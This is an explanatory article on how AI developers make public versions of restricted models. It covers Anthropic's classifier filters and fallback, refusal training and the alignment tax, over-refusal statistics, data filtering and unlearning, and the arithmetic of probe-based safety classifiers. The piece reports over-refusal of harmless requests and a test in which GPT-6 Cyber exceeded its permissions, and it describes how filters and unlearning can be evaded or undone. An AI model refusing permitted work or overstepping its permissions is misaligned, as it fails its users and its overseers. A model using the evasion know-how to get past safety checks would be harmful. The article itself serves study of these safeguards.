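# What Safety Restrictions Cost in Public AI Models Built from Restricted Ones

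## Restricted models and the public versions made from them

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are one AI model sold under two names. The American company Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is open only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted, at first a small group that defends critical software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long technical report released with the pair, describes them as two "configurations" with the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Requests to Fable pass through filters for cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects, and Anthropic lifts some of those filters for Mythos customers.

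A restricted model is a model, or a configuration of one, that only vetted organisations may use. Mythos is a restricted model, and Fable is its public version. Developers sell such pairs because their strongest models have become good at breaking into computers and at some risky kinds of biology, but are also their best models for ordinary programming, research and office work. Safety restrictions on the public version let a company sell the ordinary uses and hold back the dangerous ones. They also get in the way of harmless work, in ways that depend a good deal on how the developer made the public version.

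### Weights, pretraining and post-training

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts the next piece, repeating this until the answer is complete. The numbers inside the function, called weights, contain everything the model has learned. Developers set them in two stages. During pretraining, they run a huge amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its predictions. After this stage, the model contains a good deal of knowledge about computer code and virology, but it has no settled habit of answering questions or declining them. In post-training, developers instill these habits by adjusting the same weights further, typically with example answers and ratings of the model's own attempts, until it behaves like an assistant.

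The tendency to decline harmful requests is therefore in the weights, and both Mythos and Fable have it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious requests to coding agents about as often as other recent Claude models. A filter, by contrast, is separate software that checks the traffic going to and from the model, and Anthropic can switch it on or off for a given customer without changing the weights.

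### Why the full model stays restricted

These abilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate work and attacks. In security, an engineer protecting a server and an intruder trying to break into it would both ask a model to find the same flaw. Partners who had an early version of Mythos from April reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems, according to TechSpot. As for attacks, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit, a working piece of attack code, for an already public flaw in the core of Windows. Such speed matters most in the days between the announcement of a flaw and the time everyone has installed the fix.

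The biological example comes from gene therapy, which uses a harmless virus to carry new genes into a patient's cells. Researchers want to alter the virus's outer shell without stopping the shell from assembling. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes a test in which models had to predict how a genetic change would affect that assembly, using unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, though Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. In the system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 still could not replace the rare experts needed for a new biological weapon, but it called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos could probably speed up a well-funded expert team.

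A filter that uses only the text of a request cannot reliably distinguish a gene therapist from a weapon maker. Most complaints from ordinary users stem from this limitation.

### Three routes from a restricted model to a public one

Anthropic made Fable in the simplest way, by leaving the weights unchanged and putting filters in front of the model. Safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems, look for risky requests. When they flag one, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, usually answers instead of Fable. Anthropic said in the launch post that under 5% of sessions involved any such switch, and that Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos in the rest.

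This approach is flexible because one training run can yield any number of products. At the June launch, Anthropic gave cyber defenders a version without the cyber filters and planned another for biologists, with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cyber filters still on. (The launch post calls this second version Fable in one place and Mythos in another, which shows that the names have little to do with the weights.) Ordinary corporate customers also use Mythos 5.1 through Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs. The drawback is that every dangerous ability is still in the model. A user who tricks the filters gets the full model, and so does a thief who copies the weights, since the filters are not part of them. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card for Mythos 5 that a determined state attacker might have a significant chance of reaching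 the unfiltered biological abilities, for instance by theft.

A developer could also make the public version by distillation, training a smaller model on the larger one's outputs. In principle, it could leave the dangerous subjects out of the training data. As far as the public record shows, no developer has said that it did this, but one could have done it without outsiders knowing. Anthropic lists text generated by other models among the training materials for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but does not name those models. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, lists the number of parameters (weights), the architecture, the training data and the training methods as undisclosed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether one of Anthropic's cheaper public models learned from Mythos. The company does treat distillation as a practical way to copy abilities, since one of Fable's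 filters exists to stop rivals from doing it. Anthropic says it is concerned that the copies could lack the safeguards.

The remaining possibility is to train a separate public model and weaken some of its abilities during training. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released to everyone in April 2026, a week after announcing Mythos Preview, is a partial example. In the launch post, Anthropic mentioned in parentheses that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which means lowering its skill at hacking while leaving its other abilities alone. Anthropic did not say in the post how well this worked, or whether Opus 4.7 derives from Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 is worse at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it is also less capable in general, so the gap alone is not evidence that the experiments succeeded. Anthropic still put cyber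 filters on Opus 4.7. The case shows a developer trying to remove an ability from a public model, but it does not show that a restricted model can be turned into a safe public one this way.

### Releases in 2026

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, recounts that a data leak in March first revealed the new class of model. The releases followed at short intervals:

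- **7 April.** This is the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which went only to selected partners through Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders of important software. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) counted about 40 organisations in mid-April; TechSpot's later figure is about 150. Anthropic was adding partners periodically, which may explain the difference.
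- **9 June.** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the existing Glasswing partners, both at less than half the price of Mythos Preview.
- **12 June.** Anthropic suspended access to both models after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the system card.
- **1 July.** Both models returned.
- **1 September.** Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out, again with identical weights. Because the new model was stronger at hacking, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable's cyber filters, meaning that it accepted more blocking of probably harmless requests. It also reported fewer unintended blocks than Fable 5 had at launch, and it now let all users search source code for flaws.
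- **9 November.** Anthropic replaced them with the current pair. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the Fable side.

### Comparable models from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's arrangement is similar to that of Fable and Mythos, but it uses a single model name. Security workers vetted by OpenAI use the same GPT-5.5 as everyone else, but OpenAI sets the classifiers to block their requests less often.

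OpenAI makes its specialised Cyber models the opposite way, by training a general model further to produce a restricted one. In April it trained GPT-5.4 into GPT-5.4-Cyber, which declines fewer legitimate security requests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November to a small group of approved customers, is likewise GPT-6 Astra with extra training. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents it as a model for finding exploitable flaws and confirming that they are real.

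Part of that extra training restrained the model. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes a test that gave the model a hard assignment and surrounded it with easily hacked services it had no permission to touch. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went beyond its permissions in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

The OpenAI pair is much less useful than Anthropic's for measuring how much restrictions reduce performance. GPT-6 Cyber and Astra were trained differently, so a gap between their scores combines the effects of the additional training and any restrictions. The size of the gap is also disputed. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks, but the security laboratory Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps.

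Google gave its Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first, in September. Riley reports this but does not say whether Argon shares its weights with any Gemini model sold to the public.

### Four kinds of cost

Complaints about restricted products tend to run together several losses that have different causes and different remedies.

Safety training may remove some ability from a model's weights, because it changes the same numbers that hold the model's other skills. Researchers call the resulting loss on ordinary tasks the alignment tax. Users cannot restore the lost ability by changing a setting; the developer has to retrain the model. Comparing Fable with Mythos will not reveal the loss, because the two share their weights and so share any damage. A comparison with a helpful-only model, an internal version without the refusal training, would help. Anthropic has one and used it for much of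 its weapons testing, but the company notes in the Mythos 5 system card that it did not directly compare the two versions' performance in that testing. It expected their risk-relevant abilities to be broadly similar, which may well be right, but nobody has measured the difference.

Other abilities remain in the model, but the developer withholds them at the moment of use. When a Fable user's question triggers a classifier, Opus answers instead, even though Fable could have given a better answer. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* cites the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which saw Fable decline or hand over roughly 8 to 9% of its test tasks, most of them scientific. The two figures are compatible, since a set of test tasks is likely to contain far more science than an average customer's week. Both are averages, and an accountant's experience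 will differ greatly from a virologist's. A developer can reduce this loss without changing the model. Anthropic later revised Fable 5's biology filters, and its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes the change as a substantial reduction in false positives, the harmless requests that a classifier blocks.

Restrictions can also interrupt users and leave them uncertain, even when the substitute answer is good. The Decoder quotes a medical physicist who found Fable unusable because the word "nuclear" comes up so often in the job. The worst uncertainty came from a safeguard that Anthropic shipped at launch against people building rival frontier models. It degraded Fable's answers without notice, for example by altering the user's prompt or steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, but people working on AI training could no longer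 tell whether a poor answer came from the model's limits or from deliberate weakening. *Behold Mythos!* describes a fierce reaction that soon led Anthropic to change the safeguard. By 11 June, Anthropic had replaced the hidden weakening with a visible switch to an Opus model.

Access rules burden users whether or not a filter ever blocks them. These burdens include applying for vetted status, waiting for a decision and, at the June launch, a requirement that Anthropic keep all traffic for 30 days, even for business customers whose contracts had promised no retention. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, and many users objected. But Mythos 5 cost the same as Fable 5, at $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $50 per million output tokens, so the higher price was not a charge for the safeguards.

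## Refusal training and the removal of dangerous knowledge

Fable's filters are separate from the model, but developers also change a model's weights for safety. They routinely use refusal training, which teaches the model not to use a dangerous ability on request but leaves the ability in place. Less often, they try to remove the ability itself, so that a user who gets past the refusals still finds nothing useful. So far, removal has worked better on facts than on skills.

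### How a model learns to decline

Refusal training usually starts by having the model imitate examples. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a suitable refusal, and trains the model on the pairs much as in pretraining. At each point in the example answer, the model gives a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the piece in the example more likely. A thousand pairs can be enough for the model to refuse harmful requests that were not among them. Developers generally include harmless requests with full answers too, because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse every request.

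Imitation gives the model good answers to copy, but no information about which of two passable answers is better. Preference training supplies it. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks one. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score r. In the usual setup, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

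P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When the reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being the one people prefer. A two-point lead raises that chance to about 88%. In the reinforcement learning step that follows, the main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which protects other skills to some extent.

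Human judges are expensive and disagree about delicate cases, so developers can have an AI model do part of the judging. The model compares each answer with a set of written rules and returns a score. Anthropic keeps its rules for Claude in a document it calls a constitution. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic says the goal of post-training is to bring the models into agreement with the constitution's values. It also mentions hired workers who choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour.

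A model uses the same weights to refuse requests as it does to solve algebra problems or write French, so an adjustment that makes a refusal more likely can also change how it answers an unrelated question. These changes can add up over thousands of adjustments. The training examples may also teach unintended habits. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, seem especially prone to this. If every refusal in the training set follows one short line of thought, the model may start to reason too briefly on maths problems too.

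### The alignment tax

Researchers measure the damage by giving a model the same test before and after safety training:

alignment tax = score before safety training − score after it

*SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, gives the same definition in symbols. The tax is J(θ₀) − J(θ) when that difference is positive and zero otherwise, where θ₀ is the weights before safety training, θ is the weights afterwards, and J is the score on a reasoning test. The formula attributes the whole difference to safety training, which is correct only if nothing else changed the model between the two tests.

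The idea is older than reasoning models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of it, in 2021. OpenAI ran into the problem in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions using example answers and RLHF. People preferred InstructGPT's answers, but it did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI reversed much of the decline by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. InstructGPT was trained mostly to be useful, so the decline reflects the whole training procedure and not refusals alone.

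Lin and colleagues later studied RLHF more broadly and found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). Of the remedies they tried, the best was model merging, which combines the weights from before and after RLHF into one model.

The clearest numbers for reasoning models come from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with s1.1-32B, an openly available 32-billion-parameter model that others had made by training a chat model to reason. They trained copies of it to refuse, by imitation only, in five passes through a thousand examples. One copy learned from DirectRefusal, a dataset in which a short, fixed thought precedes a flat refusal. Another learned from SafeChain, in which long reasoning comes first. Huang and colleagues tested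 ability with competition maths (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and doctoral-level science questions (GPQA). They tested safety by giving each model 1,000 harmful questions and having an automatic judge count the harmful answers. The results below are percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
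| Reasoning model, before safety training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

The DirectRefusal copy almost stopped giving harmful answers but lost 31 points. It scored below the chat model it came from, so the safety training had erased everything the reasoning training added. The SafeChain copy lost only 7 points but still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the harmful questions. The fall from 40% to 30% in the AIME column is a difference of only three problems, because the test has 30. Reasoning training had itself made the model less safe, raising the share of harmful answers from 17% to 60%.

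Huang and colleagues thought the trade-off between reasoning and safety seemed unavoidable when a developer trains for reasoning first and safety second. But in their results for two other reasoning models, built on the same chat model, a larger loss in reasoning did not bring a larger gain in safety. LIMO32B lost 8 points on GPQA after SafeChain training and became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%. DeepSeek32B lost only one point, or two questions, and its harmful answers fell modestly, from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek32B lost so little because a larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, which therefore resembled DeepSeek32B's own reasoning. If so, the loss comes partly from training a model on text unlike its own. The SafeChain paper had reported that the training improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues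 could not confirm this.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the safety tax. Some researchers freeze the weights that matter most for reasoning and let safety training change only the rest. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* reports that others got a better balance between safety and reasoning ability by using shorter reasoning in the safety examples. This is surprising given the DirectRefusal result, and suggests that the thoughts in that dataset did more harm by being identical than by being short.

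The recipe in *SAVeR²*, from November 2026, begins with examples in which the model reasons about the safety of a request. The developer then selects training requests of moderate difficulty and continues with reinforcement learning, using rewards that a program can check. Moderate difficulty makes sense because a common algorithm for this, group relative policy optimisation, samples several answers to one request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are good, or all are bad, the model learns nothing from the request. The 2025 survey's definition of the safety tax says safety training "inevitably" reduces general performance, and its review found that even the better remedies left a slight loss. "Inevitably" seems too strong, since the loss shrank to two questions in one of Huang's own tests.

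It is doubtful how much of this applies to a model like Mythos. Huang's models all had 32 billion parameters and were derived from the same model, and their safety training consisted only of a thousand safety examples. Commercial developers can train for several goals at once, as DeepSeek described doing for helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning in a late stage of R1's training. A company would also notice a 31-point drop in its own tests and start again. The mechanism should still exist in a larger model, because refusals and reasoning share weights there too, but a loss of a point or two could easily go unnoticed among the other effects of post-training. Detecting it would require published scores on ordinary tests for both a frontier model and its helpful-only version.

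### Over-refusal and how developers test for it

A model can keep all its skills and still refuse requests it should answer, which is called over-refusal. If the training examples pair refusals with words such as "kill" or "poison", the model may decline to explain how to kill a stuck computer process or say which houseplants are poisonous to cats. The model itself refuses these requests, not a classifier.

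Testing for it takes a set of prompts that sound delicate but deserve an answer. Anthropic's set covers the same 16 areas of its usage policy as its harmful prompts, in seven languages from Arabic to Russian. Each test consists of one request and one answer, and the result is the share of harmless requests that the model declined to engage with. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has these results, both through the API (the interface that programmers use) without any added instructions, and on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site:

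| Model | Harmless prompts refused, API | Harmless prompts refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.03% | not offered there |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 0.49% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.01% | not offered there |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40% | 0.91% |

The difference in refusal rates between Fable and Mythos is within the margin of error, as expected from identical weights. Both refused far less often than Opus 4.8, so there is no sign here that the strongest models refused most often. The comparison is slightly uneven because Anthropic averaged the Opus results over runs with and without visible thinking, but ran Fable and Mythos only with it.

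Fable refused about fifty times as often on claude.ai as through the API, with the same weights. This amounted to about one more refusal in every 200 delicate but harmless requests. The likely cause is the system prompt, a page of instructions that Anthropic puts before every conversation on the site. With these instructions, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer also fell, from about 3.1% to 1.5%. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad those answers were, but Anthropic can adjust it by editing the instructions, without retraining the model.

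Refusal rates did not fall with every later release. In the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic reported refusal rates of 0.09% through the API and 0.47% on claude.ai, compared with 0.59% and 1.54% for the smaller Sonnet 5. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 again rarely refused harmless requests but handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models.

Differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point between models mean very little, because rates this close to zero depend as much on the test as on the models. Anthropic had built a harder set of both harmful and harmless prompts, but retired it with the release of Opus 4.8 because recent models scored at or near the maximum. The choice of grader also affects rates this low. For that release, Anthropic replaced the older Claude model that judged the answers with a newer one, and warned that earlier scores might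 shift. Mythos Preview's refusal rate was 0.05% in that system card and 0.01% in the next.

The results have a larger gap for anyone who wants to know what Fable is like to use, because Anthropic tested it with its classifiers and fallback switched on. When a classifier flags a harmless prompt, Opus 4.8 takes over and usually answers, and an answered prompt presumably does not count as a refusal in the table. If so, a refusal rate of 0.01% is compatible with the thousands of switched sessions that users complain about.

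The prompts are also single questions, whereas many paying customers use Claude for long programming jobs, where a refusal halfway through can waste an hour of work. An average over 16 policy areas can hide a high refusal rate in one of them. Counting refusals also misses answers that politely engage with the question but leave out the useful part.

### Filtering the training data

A more drastic approach is to delete dangerous texts before pretraining, so that the model never learns from them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology relevant to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, using the same design so that only the filtering differed.

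Their filter used a list of keywords, such as "pathogen", that a language model had drawn from 24,453 scientific documents. It kept every training document with fewer than two of the keywords, which was about 92% of the total. The strict version removed the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last phase of training, which uses more specialised text, and kept those that seemed harmless. The strict filter removed 9.4% of the documents in that phase and the milder one 5.0%, so the classifier judged nearly half of the flagged documents there to be harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, so computing power is not much of an obstacle.

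O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models still knew with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is close to weapons work but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version in which the model does not see the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and text comprehension.

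O'Brien and colleagues report no loss in unrelated abilities, which leaves open what happened to related ones. They tested ordinary biology at high school and college level, but excluded virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with the dangerous material. That exclusion is reasonable for an experiment, but virologists and geneticists are the customers most likely to notice the filtering in a public product, and the test didn't cover their subjects.

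The filtered models substantially resisted learning the missing biology when O'Brien and colleagues trained them for up to 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers. Earlier safeguards, which other researchers had added after pretraining, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which customers might do for innocent reasons, did not bring the knowledge back.

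The protection failed when the researchers gave the filtered models a biology abstract that contained the answer, because the models could use it well. A model with a search tool can find such abstracts, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same tool could find them too. The researchers also tried to do more than keep models ignorant, by training them on false biology written by another AI model. This often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because even wrong biology made them better at guessing.

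These models were small by current standards, and the researchers stopped training them once the unfiltered one got half of the original WMDP-Bio questions right. A much stronger model may be able to work out missing facts from related ones. The gene therapy test is a reason for concern, since Mythos-class models did well at it without special training and deleting papers on that exact task would have changed nothing.

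Several large developers have mentioned filtering harmful text from their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues complain that none had explained what it removed or how it checked the result. Anthropic says only that it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods" for Fable and Mythos. O'Brien and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lee and colleagues that combined filtering with distillation to suppress an ability. Lee and colleagues used very small models, with at most 500 million parameters, and tested the result against only 500 steps of retraining.

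### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to suppress one area of knowledge in a finished model. It would suit a company that already has a restricted model and wants a safer copy for the public, because the company wouldn't have to repeat the pretraining.

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtering with circuit breaking, which had been the hardest of these methods to undo in earlier tests. Circuit breaking changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes between question and answer. The developer trains the model on a set of harmless texts and a set of dangerous ones. Training keeps the activations for the harmless texts as they were and pushes those for the dangerous texts at right angles to their original direction, which should scramble the information before later parts of the model can use it. A small set of weights added at several depths in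 the model produces this change.

At first, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. It harmed general ability equally little, and it made the dangerous knowledge slightly less accessible on multiple-choice questions, though slightly more accessible when the model could not compare the options. Unlike filtering, it also kept the model from answering when given the relevant abstract. But further training on Wikipedia text with no biology in it rapidly undid the suppression. Combining the two methods gave the best results across the attacks, but even the combination failed when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the facts.

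A 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, which O'Brien and colleagues quote at the start of their paper, offers a plausible reason for the brittleness. It suggests that fine-tuning usually adds a thin wrapper of new behaviour around an ability without changing the ability itself, so a little more training removes the wrapper. Refusal training may have the same weakness.

Other unlearning methods have caused more unintended damage. O'Brien and colleagues decided against testing one of them, TAR, partly because earlier researchers had found that it made models less fluent and hurt abilities it was not meant to affect. The brittleness matters less for a model like Fable than for one that anybody can download, because Anthropic's customers cannot retrain the weights at will, but it would matter if someone stole the weights.

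### Anthropic's attempts to hold back hacking ability

Hacking ability is harder to remove than knowledge of virology, because finding a security flaw is largely a matter of understanding code and noticing what is wrong with it. Anthropic gave no method or results when it mentioned its experiments on Claude Opus 4.7, so the only evidence is the model's scores. The newsletter writer thezvi reviewed the system card in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* and found the model generally ahead of Opus 4.6 but similar in cyber ability. This could mean the experiments had modest success, but it could also happen in an ordinary release, because skills rarely improve at the same rate. Only Anthropic could compare Opus 4.7 with an otherwise identical model trained without the experiments, and it has not published such a comparison.

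Whatever the experiments achieved, the next model was better at hacking. With all filters off, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 wrote a complete working exploit for known flaws in the Firefox browser in 8.8% of trials, up from 1.2% for Opus 4.7. It also reproduced 78.8% of the known vulnerabilities in another test, up from 73.1%. (On a third test, which asks for new flaws in open-source programs, the two were about equal.)

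By then Anthropic was describing a different and simpler policy. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company says that it intentionally avoided training both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Opus 5 improved a great deal at them anyway, which Anthropic attributes to its greater general capability. The system card for Opus 5 allows a comparison with Mythos 5, again with the filters off:

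| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs in which the model made any progress towards an exploit | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source programs in which it took full control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox trials with a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated attacks with several stages | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

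Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws without any deliberate cyber training, but it was still clearly weaker at turning them into attacks. Leaving out the cyber training may have limited its ability to do this, particularly since Opus 5 came within half a point of Fable 5 on one test of ordinary programming. The gap could also reflect some other difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found an even smaller gap. In findings that Anthropic reproduced, it judged an early version of Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 of attacking small, weakly defended company networks. Opus 5 completed one simulated attack in 8 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in 6 of 10. Neither model faced active defenders in the simulations, so the result does not extend to well-guarded networks.

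Withholding a kind of training therefore achieved some delay at best. It does not seem to have hurt ordinary users much, since Opus 5 did well at programming and office work, and Anthropic reported improvements over Opus 4.8 in all its life science tests. However, the company did not rely on it for safety, and gave Opus 5 cyber filters similar to Fable's, with an exception for finding flaws in source code.

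### Why companies prefer filters outside the weights

Even if a method could remove dangerous knowledge perfectly, a company that sells to both the public and security professionals would need two models. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own networks, need the ability that removal would destroy. Anthropic would have to train and maintain a separate model for them with every release. With filters, it avoided that work and could give members of its Cyber Verification Program a version of Opus 5 with fewer restrictions on the day the model came out.

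Filters are also easier to correct. If a developer deletes virology from the pretraining data, customers who need it have to wait for the next model. Filters also have an immediate effect, larger than any Anthropic has reported from a change in training. With its filters on, Opus 4.8 reproduced 1.0% of the known vulnerabilities in the test, down from 78.8% without them.

Removal works better when the filters fail. A thief who copies the weights of Mythos can strip out the refusals with some further training, but would first have to teach a data-filtered model the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues did not fully manage this in 10,000 training steps, though their attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and a state could use far more computation.

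O'Brien and colleagues also suggest a way to sell a filtered model to experts. The developer would store the dangerous knowledge in a separate database instead of the weights, and connect only trusted users to it. Their experiments make this plausible for biology, since the filtered models could use facts they were given but had never learned. It would help a penetration tester much less, because the valuable part of Mythos's hacking ability is skill at building a working exploit, which a database cannot easily supply.

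## How safety classifiers decide what to block

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 why an image viewer crashes whenever it opens one damaged file. This is an ordinary debugging question, but finding a file that crashes a program is sometimes the first step towards taking control of it. Fable's filters have to classify the request as debugging or a possible attack while the model is already working on it.

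The first filter is a probe, a detector that takes little compute to run. It uses Fable's activations, the model's intermediate numbers, to calculate a score for how likely the exchange is to be harmful. The probe screens all traffic, according to Anthropic's system card. If the score is low, Fable answers without further filtering. Otherwise, the system passes the exchange to a second classifier, a separate language model that Anthropic trained to recognise misuse. The system then uses both results to decide whether to block the exchange.

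Anthropic gives only this outline for Fable, but says that it modelled the design on its earlier "constitutional classifiers". Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give the arithmetic for a version that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are logits, which are negative when harm seems unlikely, positive when it seems likely and zero at even odds. Say the crash question gets +2 from the probe and −3 from the classifier. The final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, which is below a threshold of zero, so the programmer gets an answer from Fable.

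Anthropic tried this system on a month of real Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received. An oversensitive probe does users little harm here, because its flags lead only to a closer check.

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, material from connected services and Claude's memory. Text that the user did not type and may never have seen can therefore trigger a block. In the crash example, the trigger might be an online bug report in which somebody discusses how to exploit the flaw.

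The filters also respond to how a task develops. 10a Labs, one of the outside firms that tested them for Anthropic, found that they detected risky keywords and also the general pattern of an attack once enough pieces had appeared together. On ExploitBench, where the model has up to 300 turns to build an attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Fable's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. The early turns of an attack presumably look much like debugging, so a programmer with a similar but harmless task may also work for many turns before being blocked.

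### What the probe computes

A linear probe is about the simplest classifier there is. At each token it computes

p = σ(W · ψ + b)

where ψ is the list of activations at that token, W is an equally long list of learned weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues got the best results with activations from every layer of the model. The probe costs almost nothing to run because the model has to compute the activations anyway. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token. Running even a small separate model, with 4 billion parameters, takes about 8 billion operations, or some 20,000 times as many.

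Training the probe is difficult because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. For example, two exchanges might open with the same question about a crash, but one ends with a repaired program and the other with a working attack. Ordinary training would pull the probability for the shared opening towards 50%, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

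Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this. They averaged the logits over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word could not easily set off an alarm by itself. They also weighted the training penalty at each token t by

w(t) = e^(z(t)/τ) / Σ e^(z(s)/τ)

where z(t) is the averaged logit, τ is a constant and the sum runs over all the tokens s in the exchange. Tokens at which the probe is confident of harm get most of the weight. The probe can then give a harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, even if the exchange later turns harmful. A confident alarm in an exchange that stays harmless brings a heavy penalty, as it should in a system where one alarm can stop the answer.

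Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges written by people trying to extract weapons information. They set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe, nearly the same rate as against a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a good reason not to let it block anything alone. The probe and the classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone.

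### How the classifier learns from a constitution

The second classifier learns from a set of written rules. Anthropic calls these rules a constitution too, though they are separate from the document that describes Claude's values. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for chemical weapons, in which the restricted topics include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted topics include common medications, household chemicals and school chemistry.

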